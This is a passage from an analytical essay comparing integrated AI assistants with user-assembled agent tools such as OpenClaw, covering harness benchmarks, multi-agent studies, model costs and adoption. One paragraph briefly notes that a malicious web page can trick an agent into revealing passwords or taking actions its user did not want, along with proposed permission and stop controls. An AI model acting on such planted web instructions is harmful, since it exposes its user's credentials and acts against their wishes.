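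|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% | $36 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% | $50 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% | $99 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% | $41 |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% | $78 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% | $12 |

A poor choice of harness can greatly reduce the share of tasks a model solves. With the Qwen model, GenericAgent solved 24.3 percentage points fewer tasks than Hermes Agent. Without GenericAgent, the gap between the best and worst harnesses is 4.4 points for GLM, 10.3 for Qwen and 5.6 for DeepSeek. The results give little support to the idea that a model works best in its maker's harness. DeepSeek's own harness came fourth of these six with DeepSeek's model, behind three from other developers.

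The connection between OpenClaw and the test made an even larger difference. In a simple version, the model had to write out its changes as text in an exact format, and the test software could not apply 69 per cent of them. OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 solved 19.3 per cent of the tasks. Zheng and colleagues then let the model edit the files directly and had the test software work out what had changed. The same model in the same harness now solved 71.2 per cent, so someone who saw only the first result might have wrongly blamed the model or the harness.

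Many smaller gaps between harnesses may be luck, because an agent that repeats a task does not always get the same result. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model a single tool. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the model in the same harness. Changing the model altered 26 per cent.

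No harness led consistently. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses. The exceptions depended on which model was paired with which harness. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others with one Qwen model, probably in part because it did not prompt the model to continue when a long response was cut off. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. The combination of model and harness therefore seems close to what Simon called nearly decomposable, but the two sometimes interact strongly in ways a user could hardly predict from a description of each.

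The most useful comparison for this dispute involves Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Code with this model is an integrated pair, while the same model with mini-SWE-agent or OpenCode is a combination that a user could choose. Of the 45 hard tasks, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode solved 38. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code solved 95.1 per cent, about 2 percentage points more than either of the others, but this lead was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Any advantage that Anthropic gets on these tasks from controlling both parts is small.

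*OS-Bench* (2026), a test of moving programs between operating systems, supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24 of the 91 Linux tasks in the independent harness OpenHands and 18 in Claude Code, while two of OpenAI's models did best in Claude Code. The six-task difference could be due to chance if these agents' results vary as much as those of the agents Liu and Han tested. Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 10 tasks in one harness to 21 in another, which is harder to attribute to chance.

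Cost varied more than success in several of these tests. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task and OpenCode cost 1.36, with no detectable difference in how many tasks they solved. At every step, Claude Code sent the model instructions and tool descriptions totaling about 16,600 tokens, while OpenCode sent 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. Tokens are the fragments of words that models process. But mini-SWE-agent sometimes took so many more steps that it used the most tokens in total. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Naman Vats and Oleg Golev found up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task among three open-source harnesses, while success rates with the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. A user who rents a model pays for these differences and may never learn that another harness would have been cheaper.

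Longer tasks provide better evidence for integration. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 2 and 12 hours to improve programs and AI models. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code produced more consistent results in their makers' own harnesses than in a shared one, although their best results hardly changed. For an assistant, consistency may matter more than an occasional excellent result, because users don't want to repeat a task several times and pick the best outcome.

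A company can also make a model depend on its harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in an unfamiliar one. Models without that training varied far less. Whoever trains a model therefore partly decides how independent it is of its harness, and good results with today's rented models do not guarantee that future models will work as well in other harnesses.

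All these experiments test parts that a user could choose, but researchers chose and installed them. The tasks also suit separately made tools, because a program's files are all in one place and automated tests show clearly whether the result works. An assistant that handles mail must work with private context, several companies' services and requests that no automated test can check. The experiments provide little evidence on whether separately supplied memory or connectors would work as well as built-in ones.

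### One agent or several

Some researchers have divided work among several agents. One team designs all the agents, usually with the same model in each, so these experiments test internal modularity rather than parts from different suppliers. They still show what a person might face with one agent for email, another for the calendar and a third for shopping.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising a group: agents that work separately, agents under a coordinator, agents that debate, and a mixture of coordination and debate. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, with the same tools and instructions and roughly equal computing budgets.

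The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a coordinated group scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent, because several agents could study news, company filings and other sources at the same time. In a planning task based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous one, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. The single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A coordinated group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check materials that all the agents could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

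On common office tasks, the ones most like moving a meeting, groups of agents scored between 11 per cent worse and 6 per cent better than one agent. Kim and colleagues also estimated that agents working separately multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2, and coordinated agents by 4.4. These figures measure extra work, inferred from the agents' records. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

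Kim and colleagues suggested as a practical rule that adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time, and hurts when it succeeds more often. The statistical basis for this rule is weak. The effect behind it was no longer statistically significant under one of their stricter corrections, and the check that supported it used only 20 tasks for each combination.

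Yang and Shi (2026) found in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the 45 per cent rule did not hold up when the agents had to serve a customer. They simulated about 7,950 conversations with airline, retail and telephone customers, using another AI model as the customer. One system had a single agent. The other had one agent to plan and talk to the customer, one to read and change the database, and one to advise on company policy. Both systems had the same limit on generated text. In the main analysis, the three-agent system succeeded 28 percentage points less often on average (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 44 points). It also did worse than the single agent in both cases where the rule predicted a gain. Without the text limit, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

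This is strong evidence against that particular division of labour, but the system had a serious fault: the planning agent could not see the descriptions of tools that only the database agent had. When the planning agent ordered a change to a record, the database agent departed from the order about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a repair but did not run it on the full test. The same problem could affect someone whose shopping agent has no description of what their calendar agent can do.

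This suggests that people should usually prefer one agent with many tools to several agents that have to pass all their context to each other, unless the work divides naturally into parts that can run in parallel. It doesn't count against OpenClaw as most people would use it, since a single agent can use a model, a harness and connectors from different suppliers.

### How far behind open-weight models are

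People who combine tools can rent a closed model, so they need not accept a weaker one. The gap between open-weight and closed models matters to those who want to avoid renting. Comparisons of the two kinds of model still test a part of the setup that users can choose.

Dash's estimate of a six-month lag is about right for some work and too short for other work. In Li and colleagues' long research tasks, which ran every model in the same harness, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 0.757 out of 1 on the best of three attempts, compared with 0.790 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.772 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was slightly more consistent than GPT-5.5. At list prices, without discounts for repeated text, it cost $33 per task, compared with about $90 for Opus and $16.50 for GPT-5.5. Another open-weight model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, came close to GLM-5.2 on its best attempts but was much further behind on average.

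The gap is wider for models that people could run themselves. Liu and Han ran two Qwen models on their own machines. The better one, with 27 billion parameters, solved 70 to 79 per cent of the larger set of tasks, depending on the harness. Opus 5.5 solved 93 to 95 per cent of a slightly smaller selection. On the 45 hard tasks, the Qwen model solved 14 to 20, and Opus solved 36 to 38. At the precision Liu and Han used, the Qwen model's parameters alone take up about 54 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers have available.

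The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice between mature harnesses. A user who switches from Claude Code to an open harness but keeps renting Opus loses little on these tasks. Replacing Opus with a model run at home as well lowers the score on ordinary repairs by about 15 points and loses roughly half of the hard ones. The smaller model may be good enough for an errand such as moving a meeting, but programming tests don't measure that.

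### Adapters that AI writes

Connecting outside services takes skilled work, which has long given integrated companies an advantage. Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that language models are removing this advantage. They predict "universal interoperability", in which AI can connect any two digital services, even if their owners didn't plan for it.

The argument for combined tools rests on two abilities. A model can read the technical descriptions of two services, work out that "start_time" in one means "begins" in the other, and write an adapter, a small program that translates between them. If a service offers no connection for programs, an agent can use its website by reading the page, clicking buttons and filling in forms. On WebArena, a test of such website tasks, the best agents' success rate rose from about 9 per cent in 2023 to 71.6 per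 cent in January 2026, compared with about 78 per cent for people.

If they are right, the cost of interfaces in Clark and Baldwin's calculation falls, and an assistant is worth dividing into more parts. Halving that cost in the earlier example would quadruple the best number of modules. A small charity or a town council could also connect old systems that no software company would bother to support. Morozov's language app is already a modest example of this.

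Marro and Torr acknowledge substantial drawbacks. A malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords or taking actions its user did not want. A model can match the wrong fields or leave one out, corrupting data without any visible error. A small change to a website can break an adapter in ways that are hard to trace, and a collection of AI-written adapters can become a tangle of hidden dependencies that somebody has to maintain. People who only watch an automatic system become worse at stepping in when it fails. Users who are no longer locked in to a shop or social network may instead become locked in to the agent they use to reach it.

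They think engineers and governments can solve these problems. They propose signed lists of what each agent may do, software that checks every action against the list, and a way to undo or stop actions that break the rules. They also want shared, tested examples of common adapters. These proposals are sensible, but the paper argues for them without measuring how much work an adapter takes to write, how long it keeps working or how often it corrupts data.

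The claim that closed services can no longer keep agents out is too strong. Marro and Torr themselves describe websites that send suspected AI visitors through mazes of meaningless pages, and the law may also block agents. Even without such resistance, a success rate of 71.6 per cent is low for errands that require several tasks in a row. At that rate, two independent website tasks would both succeed only about half the time.

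Adapters are more promising when a model writes the code once and a person or a test checks it before use. The code then does the same thing each time until one of the services changes, whereas an agent that works out the translation again on every run can make a new mistake each time. But it is easy to assume that an adapter works well because it connects. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the simple connection gave OpenClaw access to the task but wasted most of the model's ability.

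### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair test would give the same everyday tasks to an integrated assistant and to a set of tools that users combined themselves. Both should use the same model and have the same budget, and the comparison should include the time people spend setting up and repairing each one. None of the experiments described here did all of this.

The tasks would include moving meetings, finding receipts and arranging refunds, some of them across services the integrated company does not own. The researchers would randomly assign ordinary people to one kind of assistant and have them set it up themselves. They would need several hundred tasks, since Liu and Han calculated that even 445 would detect a 5-point difference only about 80% of the time. They would also have to repeat runs and check for silent mistakes, because sending a client the wrong message is worse than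 sending none.

Using the same model on both sides isolates the effect of combining tools, but it can hide an advantage of integration if the company would otherwise train its model for its own harness. A second comparison should therefore let each side use the best model it can get at the same price.

Set-up time could easily reverse the result. Suppose the integrated assistant takes ten minutes to set up and the separate tools take six hours, but the tools save two extra minutes a day because they fit the user's work better. The user recovers the additional 350 minutes after 175 days. If a model update or a broken connector requires an hour of repairs every month, the repairs take about as much time as the tools save, and the user never recovers the set-up time. The test would have to run for months to show this, because a single afternoon's comparison would favour whichever product was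 easier to install.

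## Whether people will assemble their own tools

Separately supplied tools could match an integrated assistant in every test and still matter little if few people are willing to combine them. Some of the best evidence on that willingness dates from around 1990, when researchers watched office workers decide whether to change their software. Studies of AI tools mostly cover people who already use them.

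### Customisation at MIT

Wendy Mackay's *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software* (1991) reports a four-month study of 51 of the people who ran Project Athena, a network of more than a thousand workstations at MIT. They included secretaries, managers and programmers, and 23 of them had taken at most one computing course. Mackay interviewed them in their offices, gave them questionnaires and examined automatic records of changes to their settings. Participants could change menus, fonts, keyboard shortcuts, window layouts and much else without writing code.

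Mackay did not offer them a list of reasons. These are the ones they gave most often for customising their software or leaving it alone:

| Reason to customise | Share of people | Reason not to | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed they kept repeating the same actions | 43% | Lack of time | 63% |
| Wanted the old behaviour back after a system change | 43% | Too hard to modify | 33% |
| Something became too annoying | 41% | An upgrade broke things | 12% |
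| Saw a colleague's good idea | 39% | No interest | 12% |
| Something broke | 29% | The problem wasn't painful enough | 10% |

People who said they lacked time often meant that they would not risk spending an unknown amount of it. Mackay imagines someone with a report due at five o'clock. Automating one step might save her twenty minutes, but she gains nothing by finishing early, and the attempt might go wrong and leave her with no report. Many of the changes people made were conservative. Everyone who had customised anything did so at least partly to keep a familiar way of working, for instance by making new software behave like the old.

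In *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* (1990), Mackay traced how these changes spread among the same staff. Most people (78 per cent) had customised something, but only 11 per cent had done so thoroughly, and all of those were current or former programmers. Everyone borrowed at least some settings files from colleagues. The most skilled programmers put their files where anyone could copy them, but most colleagues found them hard to use. About one person in five acted as what Mackay called a translator. Translators usually knew less about the system than the top programmers, but they talked to colleagues about what they needed and adapted files for them.

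Borrowing other people's customizations could also go wrong. At a corporate laboratory, Mackay followed 18 people who used a program that sorted email by rules. One person copied a colleague's entire set of almost 100 rules, found that they did not suit him, and stopped using the program for months.

Allan MacLean and colleagues, who proposed the gentle slope from using a tool to changing it, also found in 1990 that customisation depends on other people. They developed Buttons, a system of modifiable on-screen buttons that ran small pieces of code. Paul Dourish, who studies how groups work with computers, writes that Buttons succeeded partly because of a "tailoring culture", a shared understanding that changing one's buttons was acceptable. This finding comes from the designers' experience with their own system, so it is better evidence of what encourages people to customise than of how many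 would do it.

Spreadsheets brought the same division of labour to many more people. Bonnie Nardi and James Miller, whose research Mackay cites, found that people in organisations shared spreadsheets extensively, and they described users ranging from beginners through "local developers" to professional programmers. Beginners benefit from a custom tool without having to start from a blank spreadsheet.

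Athena's staff worked with computers all day, so thorough customisers were probably rarer in other offices. But the staff also had to edit many of their settings files by hand, and AI can now do much of that work.

### Software for one person

In *The age of personalized software*, Saffron describes using AI coding agents to improve a window he disliked, the one his Linux system showed when he wanted to share his screen on a call. Someone had asked for a better one in 2022, and Saffron thought it would take a specialist about a week to write. With the agents, he had a version he liked in an hour or so. He kept it to himself because he did not know the programming language well and thought it unfair to ask the project's maintainer to check so much machine-written code. He calls the result "software for one" and thinks such programs will become common, but he writes that "you still need to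 be a programmer" to use AI coding tools effectively.

A primary-school teacher's experience suggests that this requirement is weakening. According to *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), the teacher, one of its authors, made an app for managing school trips by describing it to Google's tool in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, but the app worked in the end without help from an expert. But she was not a typical beginner, since she had completed an online course on Google's AI and made more than twenty other things with it.

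*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who make software by prompting an AI, including professional developers, novices and people who cannot code. All three groups described the quality of the code in broadly similar terms. The survey concludes that AI lets more people make software without making them equally able to judge it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites the extreme case of a user who pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the AI without trying to understand them. Models have improved since then and now fix many of their own errors, but somebody still has to decide whether a program that runs does the right thing.

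These studies cannot show how common personal software is, because they started with people who were already making it. Company usage figures do not settle the question either. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenClaw's decline, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put Codex's active users at 20 million in August, but that number combines professional programmers with everyone else. People who build their own tools in Codex also depend on one company's product.

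### OpenClaw after the boom

OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by August 2026. A star is a one-click bookmark that few people remove, so the total can keep growing even if people stop using the program.

Other measures fell sharply. Visits to OpenClaw's page peaked at about 28.8 million, dropped to 14.2 million in April and were below 10 million by late August, according to Huxiu. New stars fell from about 5,900 a day in February and March to about 800 a week. Weekly downloads from npm, a service that distributes program code, passed 1.5 million in mid-March and later fell back to their pre-boom level.

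Download counts exaggerate both the rise and the fall in OpenClaw's use. Its developers released 106 stable versions in 230 days, about one every two days, so one person who kept the program up to date could account for dozens of downloads. They then released no stable version for nearly seven weeks before version 2.0 came out on 31 August, so existing users had little to download. The decline is real, but download counts don't measure how many people stopped using OpenClaw.

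The largest source on what users thought of OpenClaw is *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, by Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026). They collected Reddit posts and comments from late January to late April and kept 73,093 in which people described their own experience. A language model labelled what each writer cared about and whether the writer got it, and human coders reviewed a sample of 400. Writers got what they cared about in 67.7 per cent of posts about how well OpenClaw did its tasks, 42.8 per cent of posts about access, including set-up, and 34.7 per cent of posts about the burden on users' resources.

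People who mention cost are often complaining about it, so these percentages are not failure rates. Reddit users are also unlikely to represent the public, and the sample excludes anyone who gave up without posting. But the pattern agrees with other reports. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes the decline in China largely to difficult installation and the cost of running models.

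OpenClaw is free, but users have to pay to run it. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) quotes an estimate of roughly $11 to $41 a month: $7 to $29 for a rented server and $4.30 to $11.60 for a cheap Chinese model. Serious work with a leading model could cost far more. On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers use their subscription allowance in OpenClaw. An analyst who used OpenClaw heavily for coding and document work reports in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* that it then cost $25 to $50 a day.

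Poor quality may also have driven people away. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw as installed completed 42 per cent of a set of errands, while the agent the study's own team built completed 71 per cent.

Some former users moved to similar tools. By late August, Hermes Agent, an open-source rival with a one-command installation, was gaining almost 9,000 stars a week, more than ten times as many as OpenClaw. OpenClaw's decline therefore comes partly from people who still assemble their own tools but now prefer others.

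### How many people use Muse

Muse reached the general public much faster. In September it topped Apple's chart of free apps, ahead of ChatGPT (Revell, 2026, *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download*). The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans downloaded it 10.2 million times in its first 40 days, making it one of the fastest-growing apps. But only 30 per cent of US users were still using it after seven days (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*). At that rate, about 3 million of those downloads would have resulted in use after the first week.

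Meta's internal data, which The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported a few weeks after the launch, are consistent with this estimate. More than 3 million people gave Muse at least one request a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. Battelle (2026) warns in *Get An Agent Who Works For You* that Meta's publicity staff had been giving favourable figures to selected reporters. Even if the figure is accurate, 3 million is about a quarter of one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Only a small minority of people were using personal agents of either design in the autumn of 2026.

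Muse also had heavy advertising, which OpenClaw lacked. Sensor Tower estimated that Meta devoted 23 per cent of its advertising spending to Muse in September and 39 per cent in the first part of October. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which would justify heavy promotion. Muse's downloads therefore reflect both the appeal of a free, simple product and the effect of the advertising.

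### Defaults, effort and tasks nobody notices

People often keep the first arrangement that works. At Athena, more than three-quarters of the staff received settings files from colleagues when they arrived, and 78 per cent used the same basic screen layout. Mackay noticed that people were most likely to customise when they first learned a program, which was also when they knew least about what they needed.

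An assistant that comes with the phone has the same advantage. Battelle thinks Apple is betting that Siri will win because it is the default agent on the iPhone. But recent launches suggest that a company's reach gets people to try a product more reliably than it keeps them using it. Siegler points out that OpenAI promoted its video app, Sora, through ChatGPT, yet Sora stayed at the top of Apple's chart for only a few days. Google can promote its agent to users of Search, Gmail and Android, but Siegler thought in October that it was not breaking through as Muse had. To measure the effect of defaults properly, somebody would have to vary which assistant comes preinstalled on otherwise identical phones.

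Set-up and maintenance require technical skill. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not use a command line, according to UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026). When OpenClaw's developers tried to simplify installation for version 2.0, they concluded that a non-technical user would also need new systems for memory, permissions, passwords and sharing, and they spent two months rebuilding the program.

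Evans argues that people often don't notice that they need a tool, which would make effort only one of the obstacles. AI companies now employ "forward-deployed engineers" to look for such needs at their customers' offices. Evans adds that many worthwhile changes require more than one person. A better way to pay suppliers may affect 500 people in five departments, and the employee who thinks of it cannot change how all of them work.

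Mackay's interviews only partly support Evans. One of the most common reasons people customised software was that they noticed themselves repeating the same actions, so people do sometimes see what to automate. Only 6 per cent said they did not know what was possible, but someone who has never imagined a tool is unlikely to tell an interviewer that they lack it. Evans's argument is also about redesigning work, while most of Mackay's examples were adjustments to software people already used.

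### Preference or difficulty

Low uptake can mean that most people don't want to assemble tools, or that they would if it were easier. Mackay's figures fit both interpretations. Only 12 per cent of the staff said they were not interested, while 63 per cent said they had no time, though some of the latter may have meant that they cared more about other work.

The OpenClaw boom provides better evidence because people spent money. China Innovation Watch reports that sellers on the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu charged 100 to 500 yuan, about $14 to $70, to install OpenClaw remotely, and that the busiest Taobao shop had more than 1,000 orders. These customers wanted the agent but could not or would not install it, so a count of people who installed it themselves would have missed them. Huxiu reports that by April other sellers were charging to remove it. The removals are weaker evidence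 of dislike than they seem, because running OpenClaw with Claude had just become more expensive, and reports of security problems gave other users a reason to remove it.

Muse needs almost no set-up, yet roughly 70 per cent of its American users had stopped using it within a week. This is also evidence against the idea that OpenClaw declined because people don't want to combine tools themselves. Many people try a new kind of program out of curiosity and find no lasting use for it, whatever its design.

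AI coding removes part of the difficulty. It most helps people like the one-third of Mackay's participants who found their software too hard to modify. It does less for those who fear losing an afternoon, since an AI-written tool can also fail just before a deadline, and it does nothing for people who have no interest. If difficulty was the main obstacle, OpenClaw's simpler version 2.0 should bring back users who are not programmers. If only programmers return, that would suggest other people wanted the tool less than the spring boom implied.

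On the present evidence, most people will probably not choose their own model, harness and connectors, even if doing so becomes easy. At Athena, where the tools were available and colleagues could help, about one person in nine customised thoroughly. AI may raise that share considerably, but it would have to rise fivefold for thorough customisers to become a majority. People may still want smaller changes, and Meta evidently expects them to. Muse lets users name their agent, create an avatar and adjust how it communicates, according to Axios. None of these options lets users replace a part of Muse.

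### When a few people assemble tools for the rest

Most people may not need to assemble their own tools if a colleague or a small firm does it for them. In *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), for example, doctors who took up AI coding early, with varying programming experience, give guidance to colleagues who have none. They are much like Mackay's translators, except that they can now make new software as well as adapt old settings.

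AI should therefore enable more people to do this work, but they may not share the results. Saffron kept his new window private because checking the code would have taken someone else too much time. He suggests that projects provide good automated tests, which would help AI agents produce code that a maintainer is more willing to accept. Translators also need to be given time. One manager at Athena received a lower job rating because she helped colleagues with their settings instead of doing some of her other duties. Mackay recommended that employers recognise and support the role.

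This arrangement weakens the claim that user-composed tools put individuals in control. Someone who borrows a finished set-up has not chosen its parts and may not know which company's model receives their email, so they have to trust whoever assembled it. At Athena, each group had a single, self-appointed translator at the time of the study, so a person with a bad one had little choice. One manager took on the role herself to protect her group from a translator she considered ineffective.

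How much control a borrower keeps depends on what they receive. Some of Athena's staff copied a colleague's file and could keep the version that worked. Others linked to the colleague's file, so their software changed whenever the colleague edited it. A customer who pays a Taobao seller to install OpenClaw on a home computer has something like the copy, though they may have to pay again when it breaks. A subscriber to Kimi Claw, a version of OpenClaw that the Chinese company Moonshot AI runs in its own cloud, has something closer to the link. The subscriber may never have to repair anything, but Moonshot decides when the software changes, and the subscriber's main protection is being able to take their files elsewhere.

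## What it has taken to build each kind

The capital and organisation needed to build an assistant differ enormously between layers, so anyone who argues that both kinds need them has to say how much of each. One programmer made the first version of OpenClaw in an hour. A company that trains a leading base model may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the final training run alone, and data centres cost far more.

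### Data centres

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October report. Tom's Hardware put the four companies' spending in 2025 at about $410 billion, so the total may rise by 80 per cent in a year. These companies long paid for construction from their profits on advertising, shopping and software. The Next Web reported in October that construction spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they now spend more than their businesses bring in.

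Only part of this money goes to AI, and even less to personal assistants. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, for example, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent much of their computing power to other companies. Both kinds of assistant depend on data centres, but users and harness makers can pay for computing by the token instead of raising the money to build their own.

### The final run and the research before it

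Published costs of base models usually cover only the final training run, when thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's parameters on its full set of data. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. If the same growth has continued, a comparable run in late 2026 would cost around $1.5 billion.

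Chinese companies have reported much lower figures. In December 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of its open-weight model V3 at $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this left out its earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared the number with American companies' entire budgets. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. Those servers did other work too, so neither number is the full cost of V3.

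Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and training other than the final runs of models OpenAI released. Researchers' salaries were additional spending.

Several developers of open models have published their chip-hours. Applying DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour to all of them gives a rough comparison of what their final training runs cost.

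| Model | Developer | Parameters | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 405 billion | 30.8 million | $62 million |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public universities | 70 billion | about 6 million | about $12 million |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | OpenAI | 117 billion | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
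| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Ai2 | 32 billion | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |

The chips were not identical, and a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computing its training takes. DeepSeek V3 has almost ten times as many parameters as Apertus but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while Apertus uses all 70 billion. Both were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so V3 needed much less computing than Apertus.

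A large university or a cooperative with a million paying members could afford any run in this table, but it would find it harder to fund the continuing search for better methods, which is where most of the money goes. A newcomer that uses published methods avoids much of that research cost but has to wait for somebody to publish them.

### Fully open and public models

Fully open models come with their training data and code, so other teams can check how the developers made them or retrain them with changes.

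Olmo is the best-known American example. It comes from Ai2, the nonprofit institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up and that Kapoor and colleagues cite. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million in support, to an Ai2-led project that builds open models for science. That November, Ai2 released Olmo 3 in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In Ai2's own tests, the larger version performed nearly as well as a Qwen model of the same size.

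Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, training it on a publicly owned machine. They released versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. The training data covered more than 1,000 languages, and the developers respected website owners' requests not to use their pages, even retroactively. Apertus is good evidence that a public body can pay for a base model, run the training itself and publish everything.

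Neither model was close to the best closed models when it came out, partly because of money. The Apertus training run would have cost about a fortieth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. To stay near the front, a government would have to pay for a new, larger run every year, plus the research.

### Training across scattered computers

Some developers hope to avoid large data centres by joining computers in many places. Chips training one model usually have to exchange results constantly, and internet connections are too slow for this. Prime Intellect, an American startup, dealt with the problem in 2024 when it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines from thirty providers on three continents. Each site trained its own copy for 100 steps, then all the sites compressed and averaged their changes and carried on from the average.

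In March 2026 a group called Templar went further with Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, so the software had to check each participant's contribution before using it.

The number of operations in a training run is usually approximated as 6 × parameters × tokens. By that formula, INTELLECT-1, which trained on a trillion tokens, needed about 6 × 10²² operations, and Covenant-72B needed about 5 × 10²³. Epoch estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, roughly a thousand times as many as the larger of the two distributed runs. INTELLECT-1's participants also used expensive hardware, servers that each held eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips rather than home computers.

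Prime Intellect took a different route for INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. It started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu, and trained it further on 512 interconnected chips. This produced a much more capable model than Prime Intellect could have trained from scratch with the same money. Scattered training works, but nobody has yet used it to replace the companies that train the strongest models.

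### Dependence on Chinese companies

Zhipu is one of several Chinese companies, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, that supply the best open-weight models. American companies now build on these models too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this dependence, which The Record covered. The report lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, and attributes the models' popularity to their low price, their quality and how easy they are to adapt.

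The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that replacing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and want the United States to build up its own open models.

The warning about years of work applies more to companies that have customized a model than to individual users. An OpenClaw user can replace a Chinese model with one command, while a company that has trained the model further on its own data and tested its products with the result would have to repeat much of that work. The Chinese developers' main power over both is that they could withhold the next release, by choice or on their government's orders. American alternatives include Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron models, though Meta and Nvidia could also stop releasing them.

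### How OpenClaw began

Peter Steinberger had money and experience before he wrote OpenClaw. He had spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, a company whose software displays PDF files, and left after a reported €100 million deal (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*). In November 2025 he wanted an assistant he could message from his phone and, in his words, "just prompted it into existence". The prototype took an hour, and Roytburg counts it as Steinberger's 44th AI-related project.

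He published it as Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. Anthropic objected to the name, so he changed it to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. During the changes, people connected with cryptocurrency briefly hijacked his accounts. He was tired and nearly deleted the project. A company with a board and a legal department would not have depended so much on one person.

Willison (2026) counted 10,000 commits, or recorded changes to the code, from 600 contributors to OpenClaw by mid-February 2026. Steinberger told Lex Fridman that he was losing "something between 10 and 20K a month" on the project (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for OpenClaw*), partly because he passed sponsors' money on to the individual developers whose free software OpenClaw uses. At the higher figure, he would have lost $240,000 in a year, which is more than most hobbyists could afford but tiny compared with the cost of a training run.

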